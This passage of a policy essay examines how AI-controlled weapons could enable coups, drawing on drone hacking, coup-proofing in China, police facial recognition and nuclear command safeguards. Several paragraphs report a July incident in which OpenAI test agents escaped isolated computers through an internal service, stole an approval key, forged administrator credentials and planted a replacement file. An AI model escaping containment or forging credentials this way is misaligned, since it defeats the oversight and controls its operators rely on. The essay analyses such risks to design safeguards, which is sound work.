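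More than 150 aircraft flew from 20 bases, and Hegseth said nearly 200 troops went into Caracas. They had rehearsed the raid, and American intelligence had spent months studying Maduro's movements. Darkness may have protected the helicopters, but people still had to fly them, fight the guards and take Maduro away. Because the raid was a foreign attack and not a coup, its planners could not count on local soldiers to stand aside. An insider staging a coup might have that advantage, and so might need a smaller force.

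Capturing the president did not give the United States control of the Venezuelan state either. Vice-President Delcy Rodríguez took over, and the armed forces recognised her as acting president. A plotter who removed a president by hacking his guards' machines would still have to get the rest of the government to obey him.

### How an army differs from a company

AISI's simulations and Hugging Face's servers are civilian networks. Armies have protections that most companies lack, though each can fail.

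| Protection | How it hinders a hacker | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | The weapon has no connection to the internet | Updates and maintenance equipment still have to reach it |
| Encryption | An outsider cannot read or forge orders without the key | Someone who steals the key can send orders that look genuine |
| Varied hardware | A flaw in one model of drone may not exist in another | Different drones may use the same control software |
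| Human fallback | Crews can switch machines off, carry messages by hand or fight without them | There are fewer crews to do so as the army automates |

The July incident illustrates two of these failures. OpenAI had cut its test computers off from the public internet but let the agents fetch software through an internal service, and the agents got out through that service. They later obtained the key that the service used to approve administrators, and forged credentials that it accepted. Military keys are often much better protected, some inside dedicated hardware, but a weapon that receives orders and updates cannot be completely isolated.

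Weapons have sometimes been no more secure than company networks. In October 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that between 2012 and 2017 testers had found serious weaknesses in nearly every weapon system under development that they examined. In one case, two testers got into a system within an hour and controlled all of it within a day. Another programme had fixed only one of 20 weaknesses found in an earlier test. Some officials dismissed the findings as unrealistic because the testers had more access than a real enemy would.

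The GAO reported in 2021 that the Pentagon was testing more often and had more expertise available. But three of the five contracts it reviewed had no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded them. Neither report covered the AI-controlled drones now entering service. Both also predate AI attackers like GPT-6 Astra, which can keep working for days and costs a few hundred dollars a run. Weaknesses that once seemed too laborious to exploit may therefore no longer be safe to leave unfixed.

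Having people who can take over when machines fail may be the most important protection against coups. If hackers disabled the drones around a parliament today, soldiers and police could still guard the gates. They would be slower and weaker than the drones, but they would not depend on software that could be hacked. An army that replaced its soldiers with machines to save money would lose this protection, even if each new machine were more secure than the last.

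### One flaw in many machines

A flaw in software that runs on most of an army's machines could decide the outcome of a coup, whereas a flaw in a single drone gives a plotter only that drone. To see how much the number of separate software systems matters, suppose that each runs an equal share of the machines and that a plotter has a 30 per cent chance of breaking into any one of them in time, independently of the others.

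| Separate software systems | Chance of breaking into at least one | Chance of breaking into at least 60 per cent of the force |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.05 |

Variety in software makes it more likely that the plotter will break into at least one system, because he has more targets, but it makes a decisive break-in much less likely. In all three cases he affects 30 per cent of the machines on average, but with one software system he gets either all of them or none.

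Using five different systems instead of one helps the army only if the attacker's chance of breaking into each is below one-half. If his chance were 80 per cent, he would have a 94 per cent chance of breaking into at least 60 per cent of a force with five systems, compared with 80 per cent if the whole force used one. An army facing much stronger AI attackers would therefore have to make each system harder to break into, as well as using different ones.

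The protection from varied software also depends on what the remaining machines do. If they did nothing, a plotter who needed only a tenth of the force, as Davidson suggested, would do better against ten systems than against one. With a 30 per cent chance of breaking into each, he would have a 97 per cent chance of breaking into at least one. Taking control of machines is harder than breaking into them, so 30 per cent may be far too high an estimate for a takeover. Even so, an army with varied software would also need uncompromised machines, or people, able to resist the compromised ones.

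Common software can undo this variety without anyone noticing. The system that Special Operations Command is building for drones from different manufacturers could do this. The channel that delivers updates could too, because machines trust what comes through it. In July, OpenAI's agents replaced a trusted file in the shared service with their own version. OpenAI found no evidence that any other computer had fetched that version, but a computer that did could have run the agents' code automatically.

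But sharing software also helps defenders. They can put their best engineers on one system and repair a flaw everywhere at once, while an army with ten systems might neglect several of them. The safest compromise may be to share designs and security standards but keep separate keys, update channels and control systems, so that a single break-in cannot spread through the whole force.

### Who gets the strongest models

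Small groups got the best cyber models of 2026 first. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected customers and to partners such as Apple and Google, so they could find and fix flaws in important software before similar models became common. This is a reasonable way to help defenders, but it also created the exclusive access Davidson and colleagues warned about.

By early May, GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best models on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months in 2025 and that the gap had since narrowed. It could not say whether they would match the latest advances as quickly.

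A month's lead might still be enough for a plotter who was ready to use it, since the coup could be over in a night. But his political opportunity would have to come during that month, so a brief lead is much less useful than a lasting one.

People inside an AI company also have an advantage that comparisons between models don't measure. Only a few OpenAI staff used the model that drove the July attack, and OpenAI never intended to release it. The public versions of the Astra models have safeguards against cyber-attacks that AISI's test versions lacked. An employee who can switch those safeguards off therefore has a stronger hacking tool than any customer, even when the model is on sale to everyone.

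Making the models more widely available would reduce that advantage but also help more attackers. The research organisation RAND describes this danger in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. RAND also saw one AI model use the progress a different model had made in breaking into a system, which could make it harder to tell who was responsible for an attack.

Most of those new attackers could not seize power, because hacking alone would not give them troops or a claim to office. But they could do a great deal of damage, which a president might use as a pretext for emergency rule. The president could easily exaggerate a cyber-attack of unknown origin, and a legislature with two hours to vote could hardly investigate it.

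*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends keeping the best AI available to many parties, within and between countries, to prevent an extreme concentration of power. That is probably right for defensive uses of the models against coups. It is a weaker argument for removing safeguards, because a legislature doesn't need thousands of members of the public to have an unrestricted hacking tool to protect itself from the president.

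AI can help defenders as much as attackers. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes using AI to strengthen systems and detect threats. When AISI tried several models on a copy of one of its systems, each found weaknesses worth fixing. Defenders can also give their models the source code and let them search for flaws for months before an attack, whereas a plotter may have to work in secret with less information.

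Armies may struggle to use this advantage, because they must fix flaws as well as find them. Haigh advised organisations to deal with weaknesses within hours, not days, and to take offline any old systems that they cannot update. A company can often install a repair the same evening, but an army has good reason to test an update to an armed drone first, because a faulty update could kill someone. An army also cannot retire an old missile system that it needs in a war.

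Detection might also come too late. Hugging Face expelled the agents on 13 July, two days after they first ran commands on its servers. That was faster than OpenAI managed, and it limited the damage for a company, but a parliament surrounded by hijacked machines would need help the same night.

It also matters who the defenders work for. In the United States, Cyber Command answers to the president, as do the agencies that protect most federal networks. They could stop a foreign hacker or a rebellious general, but they would be poorly placed to stop a president who ordered the hacking himself. If a government gave the strongest defensive models only to such agencies, the legislature and courts would have to trust the executive to tell them whether someone had tampered with the machines outside their buildings. If the legislature and courts had the same models, their own security teams could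 check.

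## China: surveillance, purges and a ruler's dependence on his army

An autocrat has little to fear from courts or legislatures, but his own officers can remove him. An army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. China's leader, Xi Jinping, has removed most of his top generals since 2023. Over the past decade his police have bought facial recognition on a huge scale, and his army wants to use AI more in war. China therefore offers some evidence on how far machines could reduce a ruler's dependence on the people who guard him.

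### Why a strong army might stay loyal

According to the older argument, a ruler with more dangerous enemies needs a stronger army, which is more likely to stage a coup. He must either accept that risk or keep the army weak and hope that his enemies do not attack.

McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, object that a general who takes power also inherits the old ruler's enemies. When soldiers overthrew Mali's president in March 2012, during a Tuareg rebellion, they still had to deal with the rebels. A general considering a coup must therefore expect to defeat the ruler and then the ruler's enemies.

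In their model, serving the ruler is worth *b* to the general, on a scale from 0 (death or prison) to 1 (ruling the country himself). The army's strength, *s*, is the general's competence multiplied by his resources. The ruler's own defences have a strength of 1 and the outside threat has a strength of *T*. Each side's chance of winning a fight is its share of the two sides' combined strength, so a coup succeeds with probability *s*/(*s* + 1) and the army defeats the threat with probability *s*/(*s* + *T*). Attempting a coup also lowers the general's payoff by *c*.

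Loyalty is therefore worth *b* × *s*/(*s* + *T*) to him, and a coup is worth *s*/(*s* + 1) × *s*/(*s* + *T*) − *c*. The table compares two armies, using the values McMahon and Slantchev chose for their graphs: *b* = 0.25, *c* = 0.30, and threats (*T*) of 1 and 4.

| Army's strength | Threat | Chance of defeating the threat | Value of loyalty | Value of a coup | General's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
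| 2 | Weak (1) | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.14 | Loyalty |
| 2 | Strong (4) | 0.33 | 0.08 | −0.08 | Loyalty |
| 4 | Weak (1) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.34 | Coup |
| 4 | Strong (4) | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.10 | Loyalty |

The stronger army revolts when the enemy is weak but stays loyal when the enemy is dangerous. A ruler who knows how dangerous his enemies are can always choose an army that will not revolt, but a ruler whose general knows more about the threat than he does can choose the wrong one. He faces a coup if he builds the stronger army and the enemy is weak, while the weaker army has only a one-in-three chance of saving him from a strong enemy.

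Piplani and Talmadge found that coups are less common during wars, a result McMahon and Slantchev cite. This fits the model, but officers also have fewer opportunities to plot during wars and less idea of who would join them.

An army can also betray a ruler by standing aside and letting an uprising or a rebellion succeed, as Paine (2022) points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*. Competent armies often survive a change of regime, so their officers may see little reason to save a dictator unless his opponents threaten the whole elite. To be safe, a ruler therefore needs soldiers who will not attack him and who will fight for him against a crowd.

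### The price of coup-proofing

Rulers can make loyalty more rewarding by choosing officers from groups that do well under the regime. Saddam Hussein of Iraq favoured Sunni Arabs, members of his Ba'ath party and men from around his home town, Tikrit. In Syria, the Assad family gave new T-72 tanks first to units commanded by members of its own Alawite minority.

Other methods make a coup harder to carry out. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, who had come to power in a coup, deliberately kept his army weak. Some rulers build up rival forces, move officers to new posts before they gain a personal following, or have secret police watch the officers. They may also purge anyone who seems too powerful.

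These methods can make a ruler's armed forces less effective. An officer who owes his job to his family may be a poor commander, and rival forces that distrust each other may fight badly together. Inkstick's *Civil Workshopping Part II* cites Caitlin Talmadge's finding that personalist rulers, who concentrate power in their own hands, tend to have ineffective armed forces. According to the same article, such rulers are especially prone to rebellions by breakaway parts of the army. Officers kept away from the capital cannot easily stage a coup, but they can prepare a rebellion elsewhere.

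McMahon and Slantchev doubt that rulers want incompetent generals. In their model, a ruler does best with a capable general from a privileged group, and he limits the general's resources if he is worried. Many of Saddam's favourites performed badly after Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, and he replaced them with better commanders. He does not seem to have tolerated talent only because of the war. Of the 27 men who served under him in the high command in 1987–88, near the end of the war, 11 kept their posts and eight were promoted over the next two or three years. Two died, two retired, and McMahon and Slantchev could not trace the other four. The evidence covers a small group in one country, but it suggests that coup-proofing does not always require a ruler to choose loyalty over skill.

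### How the party controls China's army

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) answers to the Communist Party, not to the government. Xi leads it as chairman of the Central Military Commission, the party's highest military body. He also chairs a state commission of the same name, according to The Rio Times' *China’s Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026).

The party also has its own people throughout the army. Major units have a political commissar of the same rank as the commander, and the two share responsibility for important decisions. Commissars oversee political education and party discipline and have a say in promotions. They report through a separate chain, and since Xi's 2016 reorganisation, discipline inspectors and auditors have reported directly to the commission. A commander plotting a coup would have to win over his commissar or remove him, and would risk exposure by people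 he does not command.

China makes less use of the rival forces that De Bruin studied. The People's Armed Police, the country's large paramilitary force, has answered only to the Central Military Commission since 2018. The party relies more on watching officers than on having one force guard it against another.

This system did not stop Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, from refusing in May 1989 to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. His refusal alone did not stop the operation, because the party could replace him before the assault. It jailed him and sent the troops in under other officers.

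### The purges of 2023–26

The Central Military Commission had seven members in 2022. By November 2026 only Xi and Zhang Shengmin remained.

| Officer | Post | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Li Shangfu | Defence minister | Disappeared from public view in August 2023; the party expelled him in June 2024 |
| Miao Hua | Head of political work | The party expelled him in October 2025 |
| He Weidong | Vice-chairman | The party expelled him in October 2025 |
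| Zhang Youxia | Senior vice-chairman | Came under investigation in January 2026; the party expelled him in September |
| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the Joint Staff Department | Came under investigation in January 2026; the party expelled him in September |
| Zhang Shengmin | Former head of military discipline | Became vice-chairman in October 2025 and is still in office |

The removals go far beyond the commission. The Rio Times reports that by February 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, had counted more than 100 senior officers removed since 2022. In October the party's Central Committee confirmed the expulsion of 33 senior officials, 16 of them from the military. That was the most at any single meeting, according to Freedom Bunker's *Turning The Knife Inward* (2026).

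Officially, these are disciplinary cases. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reports that when the national legislature removed Zhang Youxia and Liu from the state commission in August, the state news agency Xinhua cited suspected "serious violations of discipline and law". The September expulsion notice was more political. According to Freedom Bunker, it called the two men "disloyal and dishonest to the Party" and accused them of "forming cliques". The army's newspaper carried accusations that they had damaged Xi's authority and the army's ability to fight. None of these charges amounts to an accusation of plotting a coup.

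Okezone's *Pembersihan Militer Tiongkok, Jenderal Senior Sekutu Dekat Xi Jinping Ikut Dicopot* (2026), an Indonesian news report, says outside analysts believe that a campaign once aimed mainly at corruption and crooked procurement has become increasingly political. They also think that removing the protégés of Zhang Youxia and Miao has strengthened Xi's hold on the army. This is plausible, but the party publishes too little evidence for outsiders to tell whether a general was removed for corruption, for having too many allies, or for both.

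Privilege alone does not easily explain Zhang Youxia's fall. His father had been close to Xi's father, and Zhang had risen as high as a soldier could, so he had a great deal to lose from a failed coup. In McMahon and Slantchev's terms, loyalty was worth a lot to him. But a general with protégés in many commands would also have a better chance of carrying out a successful coup, which could make a nervous ruler distrust even a well-rewarded ally.

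The purges may have weakened the army. Zhang Youxia was its most senior officer with combat experience, from the 1979 war with Vietnam, and dozens of relatively junior officers now hold senior posts. The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) reports concern about China's readiness for war, especially over Taiwan. The PLA has not fought a major war for decades, so Xi lacks the evidence of competence that Saddam gained from the war with Iran. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear may hesitate to give him bad news, including about the strength of China's enemies. If the model is right, such ignorance is dangerous for a ruler.

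The purges may also undermine an arrangement that has kept similar regimes in power. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, argue that regimes founded by rebels last unusually long because their leaders share power with commanders they learned to trust during the fighting. Their data come from Africa, but the Chinese Communist Party also took power by winning a civil war. Those commanders are gone, and Xi has now removed one of the last generals whose family ties to him went back to that generation.

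### What "intelligentized" warfare is meant to do

Chinese officials use the word "intelligentized" for warfare in which AI helps to gather information, make decisions and direct uncrewed weapons. The government predicted in its 2019 defence white paper that such warfare was approaching. Xi called for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities" in his 2022 report to the party congress.

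These public statements are about winning wars, not replacing disloyal officers with machines, and treating the purges and the interest in AI as one plan would be speculation. The two could still reinforce each other. Writers in the Chinese military press have complained for years that some commanders cannot judge a situation or make operational decisions. An AI adviser might make up for an officer's inexperience, so Xi would lose less by removing an experienced commander.

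### Facial recognition and protests

The best evidence that AI can replace the people who enforce political control comes from Chinese police departments. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao et al., 2023) examines whether unrest leads local authorities to buy facial recognition and whether the technology then reduces unrest.

They collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events reported in news around the world. They then searched almost three million government contracts and found 28,023 that public security agencies had awarded to facial recognition firms. In one contract, from 2018, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

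Local authorities bought more of the technology after unrest. After unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies, police AI contracts rose by 0.2 standard deviations the next quarter. Contracts rose only slightly before the unrest. The authorities also bought more high-resolution cameras.

Measuring whether the purchases worked is harder. Places with more unrest buy more AI, so a simple comparison could make it look as if AI caused protests. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, because some combinations of weather make unrest more likely, particularly on days when people are already protesting elsewhere in China. The researchers checked whether such weather led to less unrest in places where the police had already bought more AI.

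An increase of one standard deviation in police AI reduced the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter. Police AI and cameras together reduced it by more than half, while cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect either, which suggests that the result was not simply due to local governments being richer or better run.

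Police departments hired significantly fewer officers in the year after they bought AI, and more of those recruits went into desk jobs instead of patrols. AI did some of the surveillance, but people still had to study the results and make arrests. The finding covers only new recruits, so it does not show how many existing officers the technology could replace.

The evidence has other limits. Although the weather varies by chance, places did not buy AI at random, so some other difference between them might explain part of the result. The estimate of a one-quarter reduction is also fairly imprecise, and in two of its four versions it is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. Protesters might have learned to avoid attention, or news organisations might have missed some events. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China owes its stability mainly to AI.

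In a later working paper, the same economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import Chinese surveillance AI, especially in years of unrest. This shows that other governments want the technology, but not that it works as well for them.

None of this is direct evidence about coups, because it concerns street protests rather than plots by soldiers. But a ruler who can stop a protest early may never have to order a general like Xu to attack it. Surveillance could therefore protect him from the passive kind of betrayal that Paine describes, without replacing any soldiers. The party could also use it to watch officers. Freedom Bunker reports that the party's discipline commission has promised to "leverage technology" in its anti-corruption campaign, without explaining how.

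### From generals to engineers

If Xi had machines that could replace his soldiers and would obey only him, he could make the force as strong as he liked, because machines don't need rewards and gain nothing from a coup. They would also gain nothing from standing aside during an uprising in order to serve the next government.

But somebody would have to write the software, install updates and manage the access keys that let the machines recognise the ruler's orders. That person would face the same choice as the general. Suppose he could turn the whole force against the ruler at once, raising a coup's chance of success from 80 to 95 per cent. Under the strong threat in the table, a coup would be worth 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.30, or about 0.18, to him and loyalty only 0.13, so the enemy that kept the general loyal would not be enough to keep him loyal. The ruler would have to raise the value of loyalty,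 *b*, from 0.25 to at least 0.35, or make a coup harder.

An engineer is in some ways less dangerous than a general. He has no troops who admire him and no claim to lead the country, so officials might ignore him after a coup. He could be more useful to an ambitious officer or a foreign government. A ruler might therefore worry most about a partnership between someone with access and someone whom others would obey. The ruler would also still depend on the people who arm and repair the machines, and Ukraine's experience suggests that many are needed.

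Suppliers could gain power too. Severini (2026) argues in *War by Other Means* that military power is already moving from citizens to technology firms. He says the Pentagon and SpaceX haggled over the subscription for controlling uncrewed munitions during the recent war with Iran, and that each drone ended up costing twice as much. A government could nationalise such a firm, but its value lies in the staff who keep improving the product, and they might leave.

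Chinese suppliers have less room to bargain, because the state owns the largest arms manufacturers and the party can destroy an executive's career. Private owners are also at risk. Beraja and colleagues say Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, spent months in detention after angering the party. But government contracts help private AI firms grow. Within two years of a first police contract in an area with recent unrest, firms had produced about ten more software products, an increase of nearly half, and they became three times as likely to start exporting. As these firms become more capable, they may be harder to replace.

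The purges show that the party has great power over its suppliers but may know little about them. According to a Bloomberg tally cited by Freedom Bunker, the officials whose expulsion the party confirmed in October include former heads of China's main rocket, missile and shipbuilding companies. If the corruption charges are true, executives deceived the party for years about money, which is easier to check than millions of lines of code. If the charges are political, engineers have learned that good work does not protect them, and they may hide flaws for fear of punishment.

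The party could appoint trusted engineers as software commissars, who would inspect each update and hold some of the keys. But it would then have to trust these inspectors. Miao Hua ran the department in charge of the army's commissars, and the party expelled him too. Xi could also give rival teams control of different machines. This new form of counterbalancing could reduce fighting power, as older forms do, if the machines did not work well together.

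Whether automation would make a ruler safer therefore depends on how many people could secretly change whom the machines obey, and how easily he could catch them. He can watch a few dozen engineers more closely than two million soldiers, but one traitor among the engineers could do far more damage than one disloyal soldier. Soldiers also give a ruler some warning, because their discontent shows in conversations, absences and small acts of disobedience, while a hidden change to the software might go unnoticed until the machines stopped obeying him.

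### Governments that need fewer people

A ruler who no longer needed many soldiers or workers might also care less about what they wanted. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and economies serve people fairly well partly because they need people in order to function. A state that taxed AI companies instead of workers' wages would have little incentive to represent its citizens. Severini makes the same argument about soldiers. Citizens can deny the state the force it depends on by refusing the draft, deserting or mutinying, and robots would take that option away.

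The historical evidence only partly supports this argument. Small groups of wealthy warriors dominated medieval Europe and Japan, as Severini notes, while later governments needed mass armies and so relied on far more of their people. But Hitler and Stalin also had mass armies, and most western European countries kept holding elections after they abolished conscription following the Cold War. A government's need for soldiers may give citizens some leverage, but their laws, organisations and expectations affect whether they can use it. Technology has also had mixed effects on protest. Beraja and colleagues cite research showing that social media has helped protest movements, while their own results suggest that facial recognition hinders them.

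Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI is different because it could replace people in almost every role at once. Earlier machines took over only some tasks, so even the cruellest governments still needed human labour. If their forecast of what AI will be able to do is right, history is a poor guide, because no government has ever been able to manage without its people.

China is far from that point. In November 2022 people in Beijing, Shanghai and other cities protested against the government's strict Covid lockdowns. Despite having one of the world's most extensive surveillance systems, the police could not prevent the protests, though they later used phone records and cameras to track down people who had taken part. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, partly because of the protests and partly because the virus was already spreading out of control and the lockdowns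 were damaging the economy.

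## Nuclear command rules as a model for robot forces

Nuclear states have spent decades guarding against the few people who could order or carry out a nuclear attack. A ruler with an automated army would have to guard against his officers and engineers in a similar way, and a legislature would also have to guard against the ruler. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, Torges (2026) argues that armies could adapt nuclear safeguards for this purpose.

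Torges describes an army as a network that breaks large orders into small ones. An order to take an island becomes orders to steer a ship to certain coordinates or prepare a landing craft. Officers usually obey, but they can question an order, carry it out slowly or refuse it if it is plainly illegal, so a corrupt commander can't count on everyone below him.

Automation removes these officers one layer at a time. The US Air Force is developing "loyal wingman" drones that fly beside a crewed aircraft, so one pilot can direct several aircraft that would once have had their own pilots. A drone mothership could go further, because the remaining human would only assign a task, such as suppressing the air defences in a sector, and the mothership would divide the work among its swarm.

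According to Torges, the danger depends on how few people or systems control a decisive share of the force, because a hacker, a disloyal insider or a faulty AI has to compromise only those few. The danger therefore begins long before one person commands the whole force.

### Locks, separated forces and second keys

Torges divides the nuclear safeguards into three kinds. One is integrity of command, which means that the force acts only on genuine orders. In 1960 members of Congress visiting NATO bases in Europe found American bombs loaded on allied aircraft, guarded by a lone American sentry. Two years later President John F. Kennedy ordered coded locks, known as permissive action links, for the nuclear weapons in Europe. A thief cannot set off a locked bomb without the code, and too many wrong guesses disable the bomb. A robot could have a similar lock if it rejected any order without a digital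 signature that only an authorised commander could produce.

Containment limits what someone can do with one compromised part of the force. The United States divides its nuclear weapons among submarines, bombers and land-based missiles, and divides the missiles into squadrons with their own launch centres. In October 2010 a hardware fault disrupted communication with 50 missiles in Wyoming for most of an hour, but did not affect the other 400 then in service. An army could likewise limit how many robots any one commander, key or network can reach, and avoid giving all its robots the same weakness.

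Soundness of command means that someone checks the order itself. American rules forbid anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon, and two officers must act together to launch a land-based missile. Each knows the work well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. For robots, Torges suggests requiring several people to authorise a deployment, or having machines lower in the chain of command refuse orders on narrow grounds such as illegality.

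The two-person rule is a weak example of soundness, however, because it mainly protects against a rogue launch officer. When an order arrives from the president, the two officers check that it is genuine but do not decide whether he should have given it.

### The order nobody has to approve

The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* explains that American doctrine defines nuclear command as the president's authority over nuclear operations. The president can order a nuclear attack without the consent of the defence secretary, Congress or anyone else. His advisers can argue and officers must refuse a plainly illegal order, but nobody has a formal veto. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* reports that in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, Xi Jinping, has the authority to launch.

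The American missile force can launch even if some of its officers refuse. Five crews of two officers control each squadron, and any two crews can launch its missiles. A single rogue crew therefore can't start a war, and an enemy can't prevent a launch by killing some of the crews. But the launch could also go ahead if three of the five crews refused the order.

In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training as a launch officer, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from missile duty and later forced him out. In 1974, in the last days of Richard Nixon's presidency, Defence Secretary James Schlesinger told the military chiefs to check any unusual order from the White House with him. The rules did not provide for this check, and Schlesinger had no legal power to block a nuclear order.

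Nuclear rules can also fail to protect a leader from the people closest to him. When plotters isolated Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea in August 1991, they disconnected the briefcase he could use to authorise a nuclear attack. The defence minister, who had joined the coup, held one of the Soviet Union's two other briefcases. A coded lock can confirm that an order came from an authorised device, but not that the person holding the device has a right to power.

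### Ten keyholders

Suppose a robot force has ten equal parts, each obeying a different keyholder, and a plotter needs 30 per cent of the force to seize power. He has to persuade three keyholders. Suppose also that each keyholder would agree with a probability of 0.1, independently of the others, and that the plot collapses if anyone reports it.

| Arrangement | Chance that the plotter gets enough of the force |
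|---|---|
| One keyholder controls all the machines | 10 per cent |
| Ten keyholders, and those who refuse say nothing | 7 per cent |
| Ten keyholders, and those who refuse report him half the time | 0.6 per cent |

Dividing the keys achieves little by itself, because a plotter can keep asking until he finds three people who agree. Most of the protection comes from the risk that someone he asks will report him. Keyholders therefore need a safe way to report such a request to someone outside the chain of command, particularly if the plotter is their own superior.

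A president could avoid this risk if he chose the keyholders himself. Three loyal appointees would give him 30 per cent of the force before he had told anyone else about the plot. Fixed terms, or requiring the legislature to confirm each appointment, would make this harder. The other seven keyholders would also have to be willing to use their machines against his, or the 30 per cent would face no opposition.

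Separate keys offer no protection against someone who attacks the software. If 60 per cent of the machines share one program, a hacker who exploits a flaw in it, or an engineer who can alter it, could gain twice the force he needs without involving any keyholder. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop* argues that as AI systems become more autonomous, human authority matters more during design and programming than at the moment of action. In this example, whoever approves updates to the shared program has more power than any keyholder, because he can change six parts of the force at once. An army would have to use separate programs and divide the right to update them, as well as the right to give orders.

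### Where the comparison weakens

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, while Ukraine's drone branch flew about 7,800 missions a day in the autumn of 2026. Having a second person check each mission for two minutes would take 260 hours a day, or about 33 people working eight-hour shifts. Ukraine could spare 33 people, but a target can drive away or open fire during a two-minute check.

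The checks would also become routine. Each of those 33 people would have 240 missions to approve per shift. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says that a person who must approve a thousand targets in a day is only rubber-stamping them. Over eight hours, that person would have about 29 seconds for each. The organisation contrasts this with Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 had some time to consider a single computer warning of an American missile attack and rightly distrusted it.

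A second keyholder who approved hundreds of harmless drone missions a day might approve a march on parliament out of habit. Military Times' *The military’s fabled ‘human in the loop’ for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a similar problem with the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine from the 1980s that relied on an operator to confirm its actions. It stopped so often, with such unhelpful error messages, that operators became used to pressing a key to continue. The machine gave six patients overdoses, three of them fatal.

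How much a delay matters depends on the decision. At Nellis Air Force Base in 2025, an AI produced military plans in less than a minute, while human planners took about 19 minutes, according to War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff*. The supplier had cleaned up the data beforehand, so the AI's advantage might be smaller in a real headquarters. At Nellis, a second officer could have spent five minutes reviewing the AI's plan and still finished about 13 minutes before the human planners. A five-minute delay would be acceptable when planning an attack but too long when shooting down an incoming drone.

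The United States gave up one nuclear safeguard partly because it was too slow. In 1948 President Harry Truman refused to give atomic bombs to the armed forces, and a civilian agency kept them. By the end of the 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower had transferred most of the stockpile to the forces, partly because bombs in civilian storage might not have reached the bombers in time. Commanders who use drones every day would have even more reason to demand the removal of any rule that slowed them down.

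Robots are also harder to inspect than nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors enforcing a 1987 treaty used neutron measurements to tell the warheads of the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from those of the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. No instrument can measure whom an AI will obey, and an update can change whom it obeys after the inspectors leave. Experts at a roundtable summarised by FAS (2026) also pointed out that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start.

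The comparison works better for rare orders. An army might seldom need to send armed robots into its own capital, put a large part of the force under one commander or change whose orders the software accepts. In those cases, an honest commander could usually wait for a second signature, and the second signer would not have approved hundreds of similar orders that day. Drones at the front could still operate without a second signature.

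Davidson and colleagues tentatively suggest a stricter rule, under which fully autonomous weapons could never fire on their own country's citizens. They could fight foreign invaders at home, but only human soldiers could put down an insurrection. Ukraine's robots, for example, would have to tell Russian soldiers from Ukrainians. A plotter could also claim that protesters were foreign agents. The ban would also stop a government's robots from defending it against rebel soldiers, who are citizens too. A second key would let the robots defend the government if someone independent of the president agreed that the rebellion was real.

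### Suppliers, caps, audits and legislatures

"AI-Enabled Coups" proposes several safeguards that correspond to Torges's three kinds. Each would stop some plotters and leave others almost unaffected.

| Safeguard | Plotters it could stop | Cost in war | Who would have to accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | A company chief whose products have a secret loyalty; some hackers | Higher prices, more spare parts and machines that may not work together | The defence ministry and the leading supplier |
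| A cap on the force one person can direct | An ambitious general, or a president if it covers him | Slower large attacks | Senior commanders and the president |
| Independent audits | A supplier or engineer who tampers with the machines | Slower updates | Suppliers and the defence ministry |
| Oversight by the legislature | A president or minister who prepares in secret | Some risk of leaks, but little delay in battle | The president and the defence ministry |

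Buying from several suppliers would limit the power of any one company. Armed forces can easily come to rely on a single AI model. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Claude through one platform, Palantir's Maven Smart System, during Operation Epic Fury. If officers throughout a headquarters consult the same model, they may all accept the same mistake. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call this "algorithmic monoculture" and argue that it removes the varied thinking that people need to notice what a shared model misses. Using more suppliers could therefore improve military advice as well as make a coup harder.

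Using several suppliers protects against hackers only if each supplier's software is hard to break into. Suppose each tenth of the force runs a different program and a hacker still needs to break into three of the ten. If he has a 5 per cent chance against each, independently, his chance of getting at least three is about 1 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if one program ran the whole force. But if his chance against each is 30 per cent, his chance of getting at least three is 62 per cent, about twice his chance against a single program. Using several suppliers would also not stop a president whose orders all the machines accept.

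Davidson and colleagues describe two ways to limit how much force one person can direct. Junior officers could each control a small group of machines, so that a general could use a large force only by giving orders to human subordinates. Those subordinates could still stall, as officers did in Seoul. Alternatively, many machines could act as one coordinated force, but only after several people approved their orders. Larger changes of objective would need more approvals, and a court could veto unlawful ones.

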